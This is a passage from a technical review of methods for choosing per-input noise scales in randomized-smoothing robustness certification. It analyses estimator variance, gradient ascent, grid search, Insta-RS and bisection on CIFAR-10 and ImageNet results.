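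A softened flat boundary shows the difference exactly. Suppose the soft score is Φ(t/τ), where t is the distance of the noisy copy from the boundary, positive on the correct side, and τ is the width over which the score passes from 0 to 1. The average soft score works out as Φ(m/√(σ² + τ²)), so the radius computed from it is

σm/√(σ² + τ²).

The soft radius always increases with σ, while the exact radius for hard votes stays at m. With m = 0.58 and σ = τ = 0.25, the soft radius has slope 0.82 in σ and the hard one has slope 0. Gradient ascent on the soft radius would therefore raise σ without increasing the exact radius.

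A narrower score reduces this bias but increases the variance. At τ = 0.025, the soft slope falls to 0.02, but only the few copies very near the boundary have an appreciable gradient, and their gradients are very large. For 500 samples, the standard error that p′ contributes to the slope of the radius rises from about 0.08 at τ = 0.25 to about 1.1 at τ = 0.025. In the limit of a hard decision, the variance becomes infinite even though almost every estimate is zero. How sharply a real network's softmax switches between classes depends on its training, so the quality of the pathwise slope varies between networks.

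### Averages inside the inverse normal function

An unbiased estimate of p or of p′ does not give an unbiased estimate of the slope of the radius, because both pass through Φ⁻¹ or its derivative. Φ⁻¹ is convex above one half, so a random error that raises the estimate of p increases Φ⁻¹ by more than an equal error in the other direction reduces it, and the average is too high. With 500 votes at p = 0.99, this bias is about 0.03 on a value of 2.33. That is harmless next to the random error of 0.17, but the bias matters with only a handful of samples.

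A single vote is either 0 or 1, and Φ⁻¹ is infinite at both. Soft scores avoid the infinities, but applying Φ⁻¹ to each score before averaging still gives a biased estimate. Suppose the soft score is 0.99 on half of the noisy copies and 0.51 on the other half. The average score is 0.75, and Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67. A single sample gives either Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 or Φ⁻¹(0.51) = 0.03, which average 1.18. Averaging more single-sample estimates doesn't correct this, because they converge to 1.18 instead of 0.67. The gradients are also distorted, because the chain rule multiplies each one by 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(s)), where s is the soft score. This factor is 37.5 for a copy with score 0.99 and 2.5 for a copy with score 0.51. The correct factor, computed from the average score, is 3.1 for both.

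This matters because Alfarra and colleagues apply Φ⁻¹ to the average of n soft scores at every step of their ascent, and Kung and Chen give their n as one or eight. With one sample per step, the ascent follows the slope of σE[Φ⁻¹(s)] instead of σΦ⁻¹(E[s]). For the softened flat boundary, Φ⁻¹(s) is t/τ. Noise moves a copy towards the boundary as often as away from it, so the average of t/τ stays at m/τ at any noise level, and the objective becomes σm/τ, which keeps rising with σ. At m = 0.58 and σ = τ = 0.25, its slope is 2.32, compared with 0.82 for unlimited samples and zero for hard votes. Real softmax scores do not have this form, so the example shows only that the error can be large and can lead to too much noise.

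The factor 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) multiplies any error in p′, so the slope estimate can be inaccurate even when the bias is small. The factor is 5.7 at p = 0.9, 37.5 at p = 0.99 and 297 at p = 0.999. The inputs whose certified radius would grow most with a larger σ often have p close to 1, where the slope is hardest to estimate.

### Measuring the radius at two noise scales

A finite difference avoids p′ altogether. It takes two measured radii and divides their difference by the distance between the noise scales:

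R′(σ) ≈ (R(σ + h) − R(σ − h)) / 2h.

Estimating the slope from the radii at two nearby noise scales works for hard decisions and needs only forward passes, though twice as many for the same number of samples per scale. If the curve is smooth, the systematic error from its bending grows with h², where h is the step. A smaller h magnifies the sampling error, because the error in the two radii does not shrink as the scales move closer together but is divided by a smaller distance. At σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, with 500 samples per scale, the standard error of the slope is about 3.0 for h = 0.01, 0.60 for h = 0.05 and 0.32 for h = 0.10. The step that minimises the total error shrinks only with the sixth root of the number of samples, so taking a hundred times as many samples only slightly more than halves the best h.

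Kung and Chen tested how the step size affects the result of their search, using 200 CIFAR-10 test images and a network trained at σ = 0.5. When the search ranged from 0.12 to 1.7, the average certified radius was 0.572 with a step of 0.05, 0.640 with 0.1, 0.644 with 0.2 and 0.639 with 0.4. In a narrower range, the average radius fell steadily as the step grew, from 0.640 at 0.2 to 0.615 at 1.2. They attribute the poor result at 0.05 to inaccurate slope directions and the decline at large steps to the loss of local information. If the full step were applied on both sides, the largest steps would make the lower noise scale negative, so the listed values may be distances between the two scales. In that case, the ±0.05 that Kung and Chen used in their main experiments corresponds to the good result at 0.1. Either way, steps from 0.1 to 0.4 worked about equally well, while the step listed as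 0.05 reduced the average radius by more than a tenth.

Using the same vectors ε at both noise scales can reduce the error. A direction that leads out of the top class's region at σ − h usually does so at σ + h as well, so the two counts tend to be too high or too low together, and part of the error cancels when they are subtracted. For a flat boundary with p = 0.99 at σ = 0.25, shared vectors cut the standard error by half at h = 0.01 but only by about a tenth at h = 0.05, where most of the noisy copies that fall outside the region at the larger scale are inside it at the smaller one. Sharing helps more as h shrinks, because the variance grows like 1/h with shared vectors and like 1/h² with independent ones. Mohamed and colleagues warn that coupling two samples can also raise the variance if the outcomes are negatively correlated, but this is unlikely for two nearby noise scales.

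### The estimators on one example

The table gives the standard error of the estimated slope R′ for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with 500 samples at each noise scale and a step of ±0.05. The figures come from the formulas above, not from an experiment on a network. The last row gives the first term of the slope for comparison.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function, no baseline | 19 | 131 | 1,040 |
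| Score function, baseline p | 6.0 | 13 | 33 |
| Finite difference, independent samples | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| First term, Φ⁻¹(p) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

At p = 0.99, the weights have standard deviation √6144/0.25 = 313.5. Multiplying by √0.99 and dividing by √500 gives a standard error of 13.95 for p′. The slope formula multiplies p′ by σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) = 0.25/0.02665 = 9.38, so the standard error of the slope is 131. The baseline replaces √0.99 with √(0.99 × 0.01), which reduces this to 13. For the finite difference, the standard error of Φ⁻¹(p) is √(0.0099/500)/0.02665 = 0.167. The radii at σ = 0.30 and 0.20 then have standard errors of 0.050 and 0.033, and their difference has a standard error of 0.060. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.60 for the slope.

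These calculations make several approximations. They treat a copy's vote as independent of the length of its noise vector, which is nearly true, judging by the small difference between 3,078 and 3,072. They ignore the error in p in the score-function rows, and they treat Φ⁻¹ as a straight line over the range of the sampling error. They also compute the radii from the observed share of votes and use the same p at both scales of the finite difference. If p changes as it would for a flat boundary, the 0.60 becomes about 0.74. If the radii use the Clopper–Pearson bound, it becomes about 0.4, because the bound is lower than the observed share and Φ⁻¹ is less steep there. The last column is only a rough guide, since 500 samples at p = 0.999 contain half a dissenting vote on average.

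None of this changes how the estimators rank. The finite difference uses 1,000 samples in total, but doubling the samples for the score function would only reduce 13 to 9. The score function would need about 240,000 samples with a baseline, or 24 million without one, to match the finite difference at p = 0.99. A full certification, by comparison, takes 100,000. Lowering σ would not help, because σ cancels in both score-function rows.

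The finite difference is accurate because its step is large. With h at about 0.9% of σ, it would be as noisy as the score function with a baseline. The score function estimates the slope at a single point, where the expected change in the votes is minute. A step of ±0.05 increases the noise scale by half, from 0.20 to 0.30, which produces a difference large enough to measure, but the finite difference then gives only the average slope over that interval.

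### Values and signs

The average slope between σ − h and σ + h is enough if one needs only the sign of the slope at σ. On a curve with a single peak, R(σ + h) − R(σ − h) has the same sign as that slope whenever the peak lies outside the interval. The systematic error of a large step can therefore give the wrong direction only within h of the peak, where further tuning can add little to the radius.

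Sampling error also affects the sign of the slope less than its value. With a standard error of 0.6, a true slope of 1 could easily be measured as 0.4 or 1.6, so the length of a gradient ascent step could vary widely. The sign would be wrong about 5% of the time. For a true slope of 0.3, this rises to about 31%, but such a shallow slope usually means that the peak is near.

Kung and Chen checked this on actual networks by plotting the estimated slope for several images against the number of samples. With few samples, the values vary greatly but the sign almost always stays the same. Above 500 samples, the sign hardly changes. They therefore argue for a search that needs only the sign. They plot individual curves and don't report a rate of sign errors, but their results agree with the calculation above. Sun and colleagues label each training image with its best σ by comparing rough radii at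 a fixed set of candidates instead of estimating slopes.

The sign of the estimated slope can stay the same across repeated measurements and still be wrong. In the earlier interval example, the sample ceiling makes the certified radius from 500 samples keep rising beyond the σ that is best for the final certification, so repeating the measurement there would mostly give the same positive sign. When all 500 copies agree at both scales, the finite difference of the certified radii is exactly 2.21, whatever the shape of the exact curve.

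A looser confidence level reduces this bias. The radii used in the search need not be valid certificates as long as the final certification draws fresh samples, so α can be much larger than 0.001 during tuning. Increasing α from 0.001 to 0.5 raises the ceiling for 500 samples from 2.21σ to 2.99σ.

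## Gradient ascent on the noise scale for each input

An early method for per-input tuning relies on the value of the slope, although its sign is easier to estimate. Alfarra and colleagues posted the method, called data-dependent randomized smoothing, in 2020 and published it in 2022. It adjusts σ by gradient ascent separately for each input and does not change the network's weights.

### The algorithm

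For an input x, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Set σ to the noise scale used in training.
2. Draw n standard normal vectors ε, run the network on the copies x + σε, and average the soft scores of each class.
3. Take the two highest averages, a and b, and compute the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)).
4. Differentiate this radius with respect to σ by backpropagation through the network, and add 0.0001 times the slope to σ.
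5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise until K steps are complete, and return the last σ.

The standard certification then runs at the returned σ. Súkeník and colleagues stress in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* that this alone does not make the certificate valid when σ depends on the input. Alfarra and colleagues add a memory of past inputs to deal with this problem.

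They used n = 1 for most networks and n = 8 for those trained with MACER. K ranged from 100 to 900 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 400 on ImageNet, but they used up to 1,500 steps for some networks they had trained with the method. In one example, σ fell from 0.5 to 0.368, and in another it rose from 0.25 to 0.423.

For each radius, they report the best certified accuracy over K and the training σ. They call this cross-validation, but for the CIFAR-10 networks trained with plain Gaussian noise, the reported figures are the highest in their test results. The figures at radii 0, 0.5 and 0.75 come from K = 100, 600 and 800 respectively, so no single setting achieves all of them. The choice of K often has little effect. At radius 0.5, for the network with training σ = 0.25, accuracy varies by half a percentage point across all values of K.

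The ascent can also run during training. On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues trained a network at a fixed σ for 50 epochs, then took one ascent step per image in each of the remaining 150 epochs, carrying each image's σ over to the next epoch.

Another version certifies a radius in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. It draws the noise uniformly from −λ to λ in each coordinate and tunes λ. The radius is λ times the difference between the top two probabilities. Because this formula has no Φ⁻¹, a slope computed from one noisy copy for a fixed pair of classes avoids the bias that Φ⁻¹ causes in the Gaussian version. Alfarra and colleagues kept the other settings unchanged and report improvements for this version too.

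### What the steps increase

Alfarra and colleagues fix the class that the smoothed classifier predicts at the starting σ and define their objective as finding the σ that gives this class the largest radius. They point out that an exact solution can't give a smaller radius than the starting σ, which is itself a candidate. However, their pseudocode picks the top two classes again at every step. With n = 1, the top class is the one the network scores highest on a single noisy copy of the input.

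Picking the classes afresh, rather than fixing the original class, can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose that, on one noisy copy, the network gives the original class a score of 0.1 and a wrong class 0.8. If the original class is fixed, the direct term of the slope is half of Φ⁻¹(0.1) − Φ⁻¹(0.8), or −1.06, which lowers σ. If the algorithm picks the classes afresh, the wrong class comes first, so the direct term becomes +1.06 and σ rises. The direct term is then never negative, even when the noise has made the image unrecognizable. Only the term that depends on the network's gradient can lower σ, and it is close to zero wherever the softmax is nearly certain.

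The objective also contains no confidence bound, so the ascent can stop without penalty at a σ where the top class's lead is so small that certification abstains. The algorithm does not compare the final σ with the starting one either. The argument that tuning cannot reduce the radius therefore applies to the stated objective but not to the algorithm.

Only the printed code shows that the two scores are limited to between 0.02 and 0.98, which keeps Φ⁻¹ finite. When the top score is above 0.98, the runner-up must be below 0.02, so both limits apply and cut off the gradient through the network. The slope is then Φ⁻¹(0.98), about 2.05, whatever the image. Each such step adds 0.000205 to σ, so 100 steps add about 0.02 and 900 add about 0.18.

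(In the printed code, the line that copies σ for scaling the noise comes before the loop. The noisy copies would therefore keep the starting σ throughout, and the ascent would never test the network at heavier noise. Another slip would stop the code from running as printed, so the version behind the results may differ.)

### K as a limit on the noise scale

With such small steps, K limits how far σ can move. This limit can be seen in the published results because the number of samples caps the certified radius at a multiple of σ. With 100,000 samples the cap is 3.81σ, so a radius of 0.75 requires σ to be at least 0.197. Reaching that value from 0.12 takes 374 saturated steps. The table compares such predictions with the certified accuracy that Alfarra and colleagues measured for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10.

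| Starting σ | Radius | σ required | Saturated steps required | Accuracy just before | Accuracy just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.197 | 374 | 0.55% (K = 300) | 22.49% (K = 400) |
| 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.262 | 693 | 0.24% (K = 600) | 7.26% (K = 700) |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.328 | 380 | 0.28% (K = 300) | 8.37% (K = 400) |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.394 | 699 | 0.52% (K = 700) | 4.26% (K = 800) |
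| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.525 | 121 | 0.02% (K = 100) | 2.85% (K = 200) |
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.590 | 440 | 0.05% (K = 400) | 1.02% (K = 500) |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.656 | 760 | 0.03% (K = 700) | 0.43% (K = 800) |

All seven jumps occur where calculated. In the first row, more than a fifth of the test images have a σ of at least 0.197 after 400 steps, compared with the 0.202 that saturated steps alone would have produced. For these images, σ was still rising at almost the full rate when the steps ran out, so the ascent had not reached a peak and K determined the result. The new certificates at large radii come from a higher sample ceiling.

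With networks trained on plain Gaussian noise, by contrast, 5.5% of images have a certified radius of 0.75 after 100 steps from σ = 0.12, although saturated steps would raise σ only to 0.14. The average step for those images must have been almost four times as large as a saturated step, so the gradient through the network was large.

Alfarra and colleagues varied K, the number of steps, and concluded that solving their objective better consistently raises certified accuracy, especially at large radii. For an adversarially trained ImageNet network with σ starting at 0.5, increasing K from 100 to 400 raised certified accuracy from 45.2% to 47.0% at radius 1.0 and from 4.8% to 18.6% at radius 2.0. The pattern is less consistent on CIFAR-10. For a network trained adversarially and then fine-tuned with the method, with σ starting at 0.12, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 rose from zero to 26.1%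 at K = 500, then fell to 24.3% at K = 900, while certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from almost nothing to 11.8%. The later steps raised certified accuracy at the larger radius and lowered it at the smaller one, much as raising σ for every image would.

The drawback is clearest for the networks trained with plain noise. The table gives their percentage certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.

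| Training σ | Fixed σ | K = 100 | K = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 79.9 | 77.2 | 68.3 |
| 0.25 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 67.2 |
| 0.50 | 63.7 | 63.2 | 54.8 |

An exact solution of the stated objective would not lose these images. Almost all the gain at radius 0.5 came early. For the last of these networks, accuracy at this radius rose from 40.1% to 47.1% in the first 100 steps and was 46.6% after 900. The adversarially trained networks lost almost nothing at radius 0, so the loss there depends on the network. The tables lack a control in which the same network is certified at a single larger σ for every image, so one can't tell how much of the gain comes from adapting σ to each input.

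### Kung and Chen's objections

Gradient ascent in one variable does not need a concave radius curve, and Alfarra and colleagues never state that assumption. Kung and Chen object that the method does assume concavity and that real curves are almost never concave. In one test, the curves of at least 189 of 200 CIFAR-10 images were not concave. But on any curve with a single peak and no flat stretches, small enough steps in the direction of the slope will approach the peak. If the slopes are noisy, their average direction must be right, and the steps must be small or shrink over time. Kung and Chen's finding that over 90% of curves are quasiconcave therefore supports gradient ascent as well as bisection.

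Without concavity, gradient ascent has no guaranteed rate of convergence. The results that Kung and Chen cite assume a limit L on how fast the slope changes. If the curve is also concave, the shortfall in radius after t steps is at most L/(2(t − 1)) times the squared initial distance to the best σ. A faster rate requires strong concavity, meaning that the slope falls by at least some μ > 0 per unit of σ. The squared distance to the best σ then shrinks by a factor of (L − μ)/(L + μ) at each step. Both results assume exact slopes and a step size suited to L, so they would not apply to the published algorithm even on a concave curve.

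The fixed step size matters more in practice. If the slope falls from 2 to 0 over the last 0.1 before the peak, 900 steps with exact slopes cover about 83% of that distance. Over longer distances, the ascent can fall far short. Starting from σ = 0.5, it would need about 1,650 saturated steps to reach 0.84, the average best σ that Kung and Chen found for cars, and 900 steps would reach only 0.68. A larger step size might fix this, but Alfarra and colleagues do not report trying one.

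A single slope from one or eight samples is unstable, as Kung and Chen also argue, but the ascent adds up hundreds of slopes, and much of the random error cancels. For the softened flat boundary from earlier, with m = 0.58 and σ = τ = 0.25, and ignoring the limits on the scores, the random error in σ is less than 0.01 after 900 one-sample steps. The bias is much larger, raising σ by 0.21 on average even though the exact radius for hard votes does not change.

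The closest test of whether more samples per step would help compares n = 1 with n = 8 on networks that Alfarra and colleagues trained with MACER and their method. With a starting σ of 0.25 and K = 900, eight samples gave 68.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, against 60.1% with one. At radius 1.0, one sample did better, with 14.5% against 9.4%. This pattern would be expected if one-sample steps raise σ too far, but the networks also differed because n was changed during training too.

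Their remaining objection is the computation that backpropagation requires. In Kung and Chen's measurements, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 6.50 seconds at a fixed σ, 6.96 with their bisection and 7.39 with gradient ascent. The 14% overhead of gradient ascent is hardly prohibitive. Alfarra and colleagues measured an increase from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 with 900 steps, and from 109.5 to 136 seconds on ImageNet with 400.

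With n = 1, 400 steps increase the running time on ImageNet by 24%, but backpropagation probably accounts for only a small part of that. The steps take 400 forward and 400 backward passes, compared with 100,000 forward passes for certification. However, they have to run one after another, and a single noisy copy leaves most of a graphics card idle. Tuning many images in parallel would probably remove much of the overhead. Even then, backpropagation would need access to the network's weights, whereas bisection needs only its outputs.

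### Many noise parameters at once

Gradient ascent has few advantages over a search that uses only forward passes when there is a single σ, but it has more when each coordinate has its own noise scale. *ANCER* (2021) tunes a scale θᵢ for each coordinate, so pixels to which the classifier is less sensitive can get more noise. Dividing each coordinate by its scale makes the noise a standard normal vector again, so the ordinary theorem applies in the rescaled space. In the original space, the certified ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends θᵢΦ⁻¹(p) along coordinate i.

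With one noise scale per coordinate, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 scales. A grid with only two candidate values per scale would have 2³⁰⁷² points, and there is no single interval to bisect. Finite differences would require two noise settings per coordinate, so at 500 samples per setting, one gradient would take about three million forward passes. Backpropagation computes all 3,072 derivatives in one backward pass per noisy copy.

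*ANCER* maximises the product of the geometric mean of the scales and Φ⁻¹(p), or its two-probability counterpart. This is equivalent to maximising the ellipsoid's volume. A constraint keeps the shortest half-axis at least as long as the best radius available with one σ, though the implementation solves a relaxed version of the problem. The ascent starts from equal scales, so a single tuned σ can be the starting point.

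Volume exaggerates small improvements in so many dimensions. Lengthening every half-axis of the ellipsoid by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion, while the radius of the largest ball inside it grows by only 1%. The usual ℓ2 radius depends only on the smallest scale, so a large gain in volume may not increase it.

An ellipsoid whose axes follow the pixel coordinates can still fit the safe region poorly. In *RANCER*, Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023) let it rotate. Learning the rotation for each input would mean optimising a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, which they consider too computationally demanding. They instead compute the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the image, and use its eigenvectors as the noise directions. Earlier work had linked directions of high curvature to low robustness, so they aim to put more noise there. Gradient ascent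 then tunes only the scales, and after each step the algorithm clips every scale to a set range around its starting value. Like the earlier method, it picks the top classes again at each step. They tested it on CIFAR-10. For an ImageNet photograph, the Hessian would have about 23 billion entries, or 90 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, extend the rescaling argument to other noise distributions and distance measures. They also let the noise have a nonzero mean in each coordinate. The mean does not appear in the formula for the certified region, so a well-chosen mean can raise the top-class probability without reducing any scale. They too avoid learning a full covariance matrix, because its size grows with the square of the number of coordinates. Two of their three methods for setting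 the means and scales use a neural network to generate them, which moves the gradient computation into training, so new inputs don't each need a separate ascent.

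## Grid search and stepwise search

When there is only one noise scale to choose, a search can measure the certified radius at several values of σ and compare the results. Like a finite difference, this takes only forward passes.

### Measuring every candidate

A grid search measures the certified radius at each σ on a fixed list and keeps the σ that gives the largest radius. In *Pretrain-to-Finetune Adversarial Training via Sample-wise Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2021) use grid search in both training and testing. They first train a network with a random noise scale for each image, then run a grid search on every training image and fine-tune the network with the scales the search finds. At test time they run a grid search for each input, and they divide the input space into regions of constant σ to keep the guarantee valid. Súkeník and colleagues think both the training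 and test procedures take a lot of computation.

The computation a grid search needs depends mostly on how many samples each candidate gets. Full certification at 16 candidates takes 1.6 million forward passes, which at Cohen and colleagues' speeds is four minutes for a CIFAR-10 image and about half an hour for an ImageNet photograph. With 500 samples per candidate, the grid takes 8,000 passes, adding 8% to the forward passes for one certification. The measurements don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can run them all at once.

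The gaps between candidates limit how close a grid search can get to the best σ. Near a smooth peak, the loss in certified radius grows with the square of the distance from the peak, so halving the gaps cuts the worst loss to about a quarter but doubles the computation.

A grid search compares all its candidates, so it does not matter how many peaks the curve has. In the earlier example of a base classifier that is wrong at distances between 1 and 3, a grid that includes σ = 5 finds the larger radius that a climb from small σ misses. The search assumes only that the radius changes little between neighbouring candidates. That assumption could in principle fail on CIFAR-10, where noise at two scales a few per cent apart lands in almost separate shells.

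The range of the grid can matter more than its spacing. Súkeník and colleagues point out that the radius usually has no maximum if σ can grow without limit, because at large distances one class tends to fill most of the space. In the earlier interval example, the radius for the right class never exceeds 1. At σ = 3, the classifier assigns 74% of the noisy copies to the wrong class, which has a radius of 1.9, and at σ = 5 that class's radius is 5.0. Extending the grid from σ = 2 to σ = 3 therefore changes the returned class from right to wrong. One can guard against this by choosing the class at a moderate σ and then comparing radii for that class only.

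### Moving one candidate at a time

Chen and colleagues designed Insta-RS to avoid measuring every candidate noise scale. It has 16 candidates, σ = 0.25√k for k = 1 to 16, ranging from 0.25 to 1. For each input, the search works as follows.

1. Take a starting candidate and a direction, up or down.
2. Approximate the radius there: average the soft scores of 500 noisy copies, take the class with the highest average, and multiply Φ⁻¹ of that average by σ.
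3. Do the same at the next candidate in the chosen direction. If the radius is at least as large, move there and repeat this step. If it is smaller, stop and record the current candidate.
4. After a run from every starting point, return the recorded candidate with the largest approximate radius.

The candidates are equally spaced in σ² because the variances of independent Gaussian noise add up. Each step up is therefore equivalent to smoothing the already smoothed classifier once more, or to letting the heat spread for one more unit of time. Chen and colleagues call a step down "de-smoothing", but the algorithm draws new copies with less noise. The first step raises σ by 41% and the last by 3%, so the list is coarsest at small noise scales. The resulting loss in certified radius can be small. In the earlier interval example, the certified radius from 100,000 samples peaks at 0.91 near σ =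 0.30, between the first two candidates, and is still about 0.90 at the second.

Chen and colleagues call their procedure a fast gradient sign search, but it uses the sign of a finite difference between neighbouring candidates and computes no gradient. The size of the difference does not affect the step length. The name resembles that of the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the gradient.

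Averaging 500 soft scores before applying Φ⁻¹ largely avoids the bias of single-copy gradient steps. But the search still maximises the soft radius, without accounting for the limit that the number of samples places on the certified radius. At σ = 0.25, an average score of 0.99999 gives an approximate radius of 1.07, but certification with 100,000 samples can't return a radius above 0.95.

Using several starts makes the search less likely to stop at a lower peak. An upward run from σ = 0.25 stops at the peak with the smallest σ, and a downward run from σ = 1 stops at the peak with the largest. Chen and colleagues use these two runs on CIFAR-10. With exact radii, the two runs would find the best candidate on any curve with one or two peaks, but would miss the tallest of three if it were in the middle. Súkeník and colleagues read the two listed starts as ranges from which the algorithm draws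 starts and steps at random. That reading seems unlikely, because a fractional step would take the search off the list of candidates.

### The efficiency test

Chen and colleagues compared their search with a grid search over the same 16 candidate noise scales, using a CIFAR-10 network they had trained. They report that their search took an average of 7.6 steps per image, against 16 for the grid. The average certified radius was 1.087 with their search and 1.085 with the grid, and the two methods chose similar distributions of noise scales.

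However, the search can hardly have measured an average of only 7.6 radii per image. On a curve with a single peak, the upward run measures every candidate up to the peak and one beyond it, and the downward run does the same from the other side. Together they measure all 16 candidates, some of them twice. The two runs make 15 moves in total, or 7.5 per run, which is close to 7.6. The reported figure may therefore be an average per run, although Chen and colleagues describe it as an average per image. It could be correct as described if both runs usually stopped early, but then they would miss peaks in the middle of the range, and the chosen scales would probably not match the grid's as well as they do.

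A single run that starts in the middle of the list and tries both directions would measure six or seven candidates on average if peaks were spread evenly, but it would not protect against a second peak. Even halving the grid's 8,000 passes would save less than 4% of the total, which includes 100,000 passes for certification.

### An unlucky comparison

A single wrong comparison can end a run long before the peak. This can happen in the earlier example that combined a sliver of the wrong class with a wider region, here with every distance halved. The input is at 0, and the base classifier is correct between −1.5 and 1.5, except between 0.1 and 0.15. The exact radius has a single peak, and the best of the 16 candidates is σ = 0.75, with a radius of 1.10.

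Suppose the search counts 500 votes at each candidate σ. At σ = 0.50, the right class should get about 479 votes but gets 484, so the measured radius is 0.926 instead of 0.868. At σ = 0.56, it should again get about 479 but gets 475, so the measured radius is 0.920 instead of 0.965. Both counts are only about one standard deviation from their expected values. The radius appears to have fallen, so the search stops increasing σ at 0.50, where the exact radius is 21% below the best.

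The table gives the approximate chance that sampling error reverses each comparison on the way up.

| Step in σ | Exact radius before | Exact radius after | Chance of a wrong stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.57 | under 0.1% |
| 0.35 to 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.1% |
| 0.43 to 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 10% |
| 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 21% |
| 0.61 to 0.66 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 32% |
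| 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 41% |
| 0.71 to 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 47% |

The run has a less than 15% chance of reaching 0.75. Most early stops make little difference, because they happen where the curve is nearly level. Soft scores would somewhat reduce the risk of stopping early, because they vary less than votes with the same average.

The second start reduces the loss. Its run moves downward from σ = 1, where the exact radius is 1.02. The run has about a 43% chance of stopping there immediately, but even then the search will most likely select σ = 1 over the other end point, σ = 0.50, which cuts the loss from 21% to 7%. Several starts therefore help against sampling error even when the curve has only one peak.

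A grid search with the same 500 votes per candidate makes the same measurement errors, but they matter less. Eight of the 16 candidates have an exact radius within 0.05 of the best, and if the search picks the wrong candidate, it will usually pick one of these. It is very unlikely to choose σ = 0.50, because it would have to measure a larger radius there than at every other candidate.

A finer list of candidates makes early stops more likely, because halving the gaps between candidates halves the true difference between neighbours but doesn't change the sampling error. Sharing noise vectors between neighbouring candidates would help, as it does for finite differences. Letting a run continue past one fall would also prevent some early stops, but would require an extra measurement.

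### Noise scales for the training images

Chen and colleagues also choose a noise scale for each training image, with a simpler rule than the two-run search. Every image starts at σ = 0.25. Every ten epochs, the algorithm uses eight noisy copies at the image's current σ and eight at the next candidate up. If the smoothed classifier gets the image wrong at the current σ, the algorithm moves the image down one candidate. If it is right at both and the radius is larger at the higher one, the image moves up. Otherwise σ stays the same. (The printed pseudocode has "min" and "max" the wrong way round and would send an image straight to σ = 1 at its first increase.)

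Over 150 epochs, this gives 15 updates, just enough for an image's σ to rise from the first candidate to the last. The length of training therefore limits σ, as Chen and colleagues intend. The rule is also biased towards large noise scales, because it lowers σ only after a wrong prediction. If a chance result from eight copies raises an image's σ past the value where its certified radius peaks, σ stays there as long as the classifier still labels the image correctly.

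The network trains on each image with noise of that image's current scale, and a second stage of 150 epochs fine-tunes it with the scales fixed. When either stage uses adversarial training, the attack on each image has size 2σ. With adversarial training in both stages, using an attack of size 2 for every image instead lowered the average certified radius from 1.087 to 0.898 and accuracy at radius 0 from 70.1% to 49.0%. Fine-tuning added little, since the average radius was already 1.072 without it. In Wang and colleagues' method, which uses the chosen scales only during fine-tuning, fine-tuning raised the average radius from 0.934 to 1.083.

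Assigning scales to the CIFAR-10 training images took 2.06 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 32.92 hours for Wang and colleagues' grid search. This sixteenfold difference comes from updating σ gradually during training, so it does not show that the two-run search is fast at test time.

### The objection about confidence bounds

Súkeník and colleagues object that Chen and colleagues seem to compute certified radii without lower confidence bounds. They call this a serious mistake "if really the case", and note that no code was available to check this.

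The search computes no confidence bounds, which is harmless if a fresh certification follows. Reporting the search's own radii as certified would be a serious error. For example, if 495 of 500 votes go to the top class, the observed share gives a radius of 2.33σ, but the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 gives only 1.84σ. Choosing the largest of several such measurements would add further upward bias.

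Insta-RS suggests that a proper certification followed the search. Chen and colleagues call the computationally intensive certification procedure "inevitable for accurate evaluation", use the 500-sample radius only to avoid that computation during the search, and distinguish approximate from certified radii in their experiments. But their experiments section gives neither the number of samples nor the failure probability used for the final radii.

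Chen and colleagues' numbers are also consistent with their having used confidence bounds, but don't prove it. For Cohen and colleagues' network at a fixed σ of 0.5, certified accuracy is 2.6% at radius 1.75 and zero at 2.0. With confidence bounds, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify is 1.90, which lies between the two. Without a bound, any unanimous vote would have an infinite radius, so raw vote shares would probably have left some images above 2.0. Raw averages of soft scores could still produce the zero, because a radius of 2.0 would require an average score of about 0.99997.

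The objection therefore remains unresolved, and it is still unclear whether the gains of 3% to 14% in average certified radius that Chen and colleagues report for published CIFAR-10 networks hold. Chen withdrew the paper in September 2021, calling the withdrawal temporary and saying that the team planned to rewrite the text and proofs and add experiments.

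## Bisection on the sign of the slope

A stepwise search can stop early because of one unlucky comparison, and a grid search takes most of its measurements far from the peak. Kung and Chen's method, QCRS, compares two radii near the middle of the search range and discards half of it. The method uses only the sign of the slope, which 500 samples estimate better than they estimate its size.

### The algorithm

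For each input, the procedure takes a search range and the σ used in training, and runs as follows.

1. Take the midpoint σ of the current interval.
2. Measure the certified radius at σ − 0.05 and at σ + 0.05, with 500 noisy copies each.
3. If the radius is larger at the higher noise scale, keep the upper half of the interval. If it is smaller, keep the lower half.
4. If the two radii are equal, which in practice means that both are zero, choose a half according to the direction of the last move.
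5. Repeat until the interval is no wider than 0.01, then take its midpoint.
6. Compare the radius there with the radius at the training σ, and return the better of the two noise scales.

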